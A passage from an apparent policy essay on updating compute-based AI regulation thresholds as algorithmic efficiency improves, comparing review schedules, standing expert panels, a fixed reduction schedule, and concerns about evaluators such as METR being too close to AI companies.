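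Between reviews, a regulator could run the equivalent of an update assessment every quarter. With a halving time of 8 months, each update would lower the threshold by 23%. Scholefield and colleagues describe one proposal for treaty members to review the threshold at least once a year, and another to revise it as often as "every couple of months". Very frequent changes would make long training runs hard to plan, so the threshold in force when a run starts should apply until it ends.

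Updates help less if the method itself is wrong. Suppose the approved formula uses a halving time of 8 months, but the actual halving time drops to 4.2 months immediately after approval. The table shows how far above the correct level the threshold would be when a new method took effect.

| Review arrangement | Months until the new method applies | Threshold too high by |
|---|---|---|
| Every three years | 36 | 17 times |
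| Every year | 12 | 2.6 times |
| Three-month review, triggered when the error reaches 1.5 times | 8 | 1.9 times |
| Standing panel that acts at its second quarterly meeting | 6 | 1.6 times |

A fixed method that re-estimated the rate at each update would do better than the first row suggests, but it would react slowly. If it averaged progress over the previous 24 months, then after six months of faster progress it would give a halving time of 6.5 months instead of 4.2.

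The third row is optimistic because it assumes that analysts can recognise a 1.5-fold error, and the estimates in the last section were far less precise than that. A more practical trigger would be a series of new AI models that all scored above the forecast, or a wide gap between two measures of capability. The panel would need to choose the triggers in advance and test them on simulated data, since an overly sensitive trigger would cause needless reviews and a lax one would miss real changes.

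A standing panel saves the time it takes to recruit reviewers. The Commission invited applications for its panel on 16 June 2025 and announced the members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). At a halving time of 8 months, efficiency would have grown 2.7-fold between those dates. Evaluators who already have access can be much quicker. METR published its assessment of Anthropic's research three weeks after Anthropic announced the arrangement between them.

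However, permanent reviewers may become too attached to a method they have already approved. They may also tire, as reviewers have on the US west coast. Staggered terms and a yearly examination by people from outside the panel would help with both problems.

Legal procedures can still delay a change after the panel has finished. The EU's objection period alone takes three to six months unless the Parliament and Council both agree to end it early. In that time, efficiency would grow by 30% to 68% at a halving time of 8 months, or by 64% to 169% at 4.2 months. The Commission could allow for this by calculating the threshold for the date the change would take effect.

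### The case against expert certification

Some critics expect companies to capture their reviewers. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that the company cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges compares this with accounting, where auditors who had lived with or dated the people they audited would normally have a conflict of interest.

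METR has shown some independence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is only mild evidence of independence, since the disagreement probably did Anthropic little harm. A panel with legal powers would address the complaint that access can be revoked, but it would still draw on the same small pool of experts, many of whom know one another.

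The same review appeared almost four months after the mid-July date its conclusion applied to, which is about long enough for time horizons to double. But a threshold formula can stay in use while reviewers work, so a slow review does harm only if the approved method has gone wrong. If the threshold tightened automatically after a missed deadline, companies would also have less reason to stall the review.

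Another objection is that certification would make a rough guess look precise. The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues compare start regulating at anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a gap equal to almost nine years of algorithmic progress at a halving time of 8 months. It seems odd to adjust such a number by 23% every quarter. In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025) makes the related criticism that the EU Act's category of "systemic risk" stands in for uncertainty about AI models and does not resolve it.

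Leaving the threshold unchanged is also a guess, because it assumes that efficiency has stopped growing. Reviewers can show the uncertainty by publishing a range of estimates, and officials can change the threshold only by a factor of two each time. If the compute needed for the same performance halves every 8 months, they would change the threshold every 8 months.

The strongest alternative to certification is a fixed schedule, such as a law that cuts the threshold to a third of its level every year. Developers could plan years ahead, and nobody could gain by withholding data, lobbying reviewers or postponing a meeting. Unlike a stock assessment, a schedule has no inputs, such as natural mortality, for people to dispute once it is in force.

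It also can't change with new evidence. If the halving time were 4.2 months, the threshold would be 5.8 times too high after two years. If efficiency grew by only 2.1 times a year, the threshold would be half the correct level. A single invention could cause a similar error. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about as much as two years of ordinary progress.

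A schedule would not end the lobbying either, because companies and campaigners would fight over its rate before the law passed and over amendments once it looked outdated. Without an approved method, legislators would have no agreed way to judge who was right.

The two approaches can be combined. The schedule would apply by default, and officials could depart from it only if a certified model showed that the threshold was wrong by more than a factor of two. If the true halving time were 4.2 months, the error would reach that size in about nine months. Many small disputes about data would have no effect on the threshold. People would still have a strong reason to manipulate an estimate close to the twofold limit, and the regulator would have to tolerate errors up to that limit.
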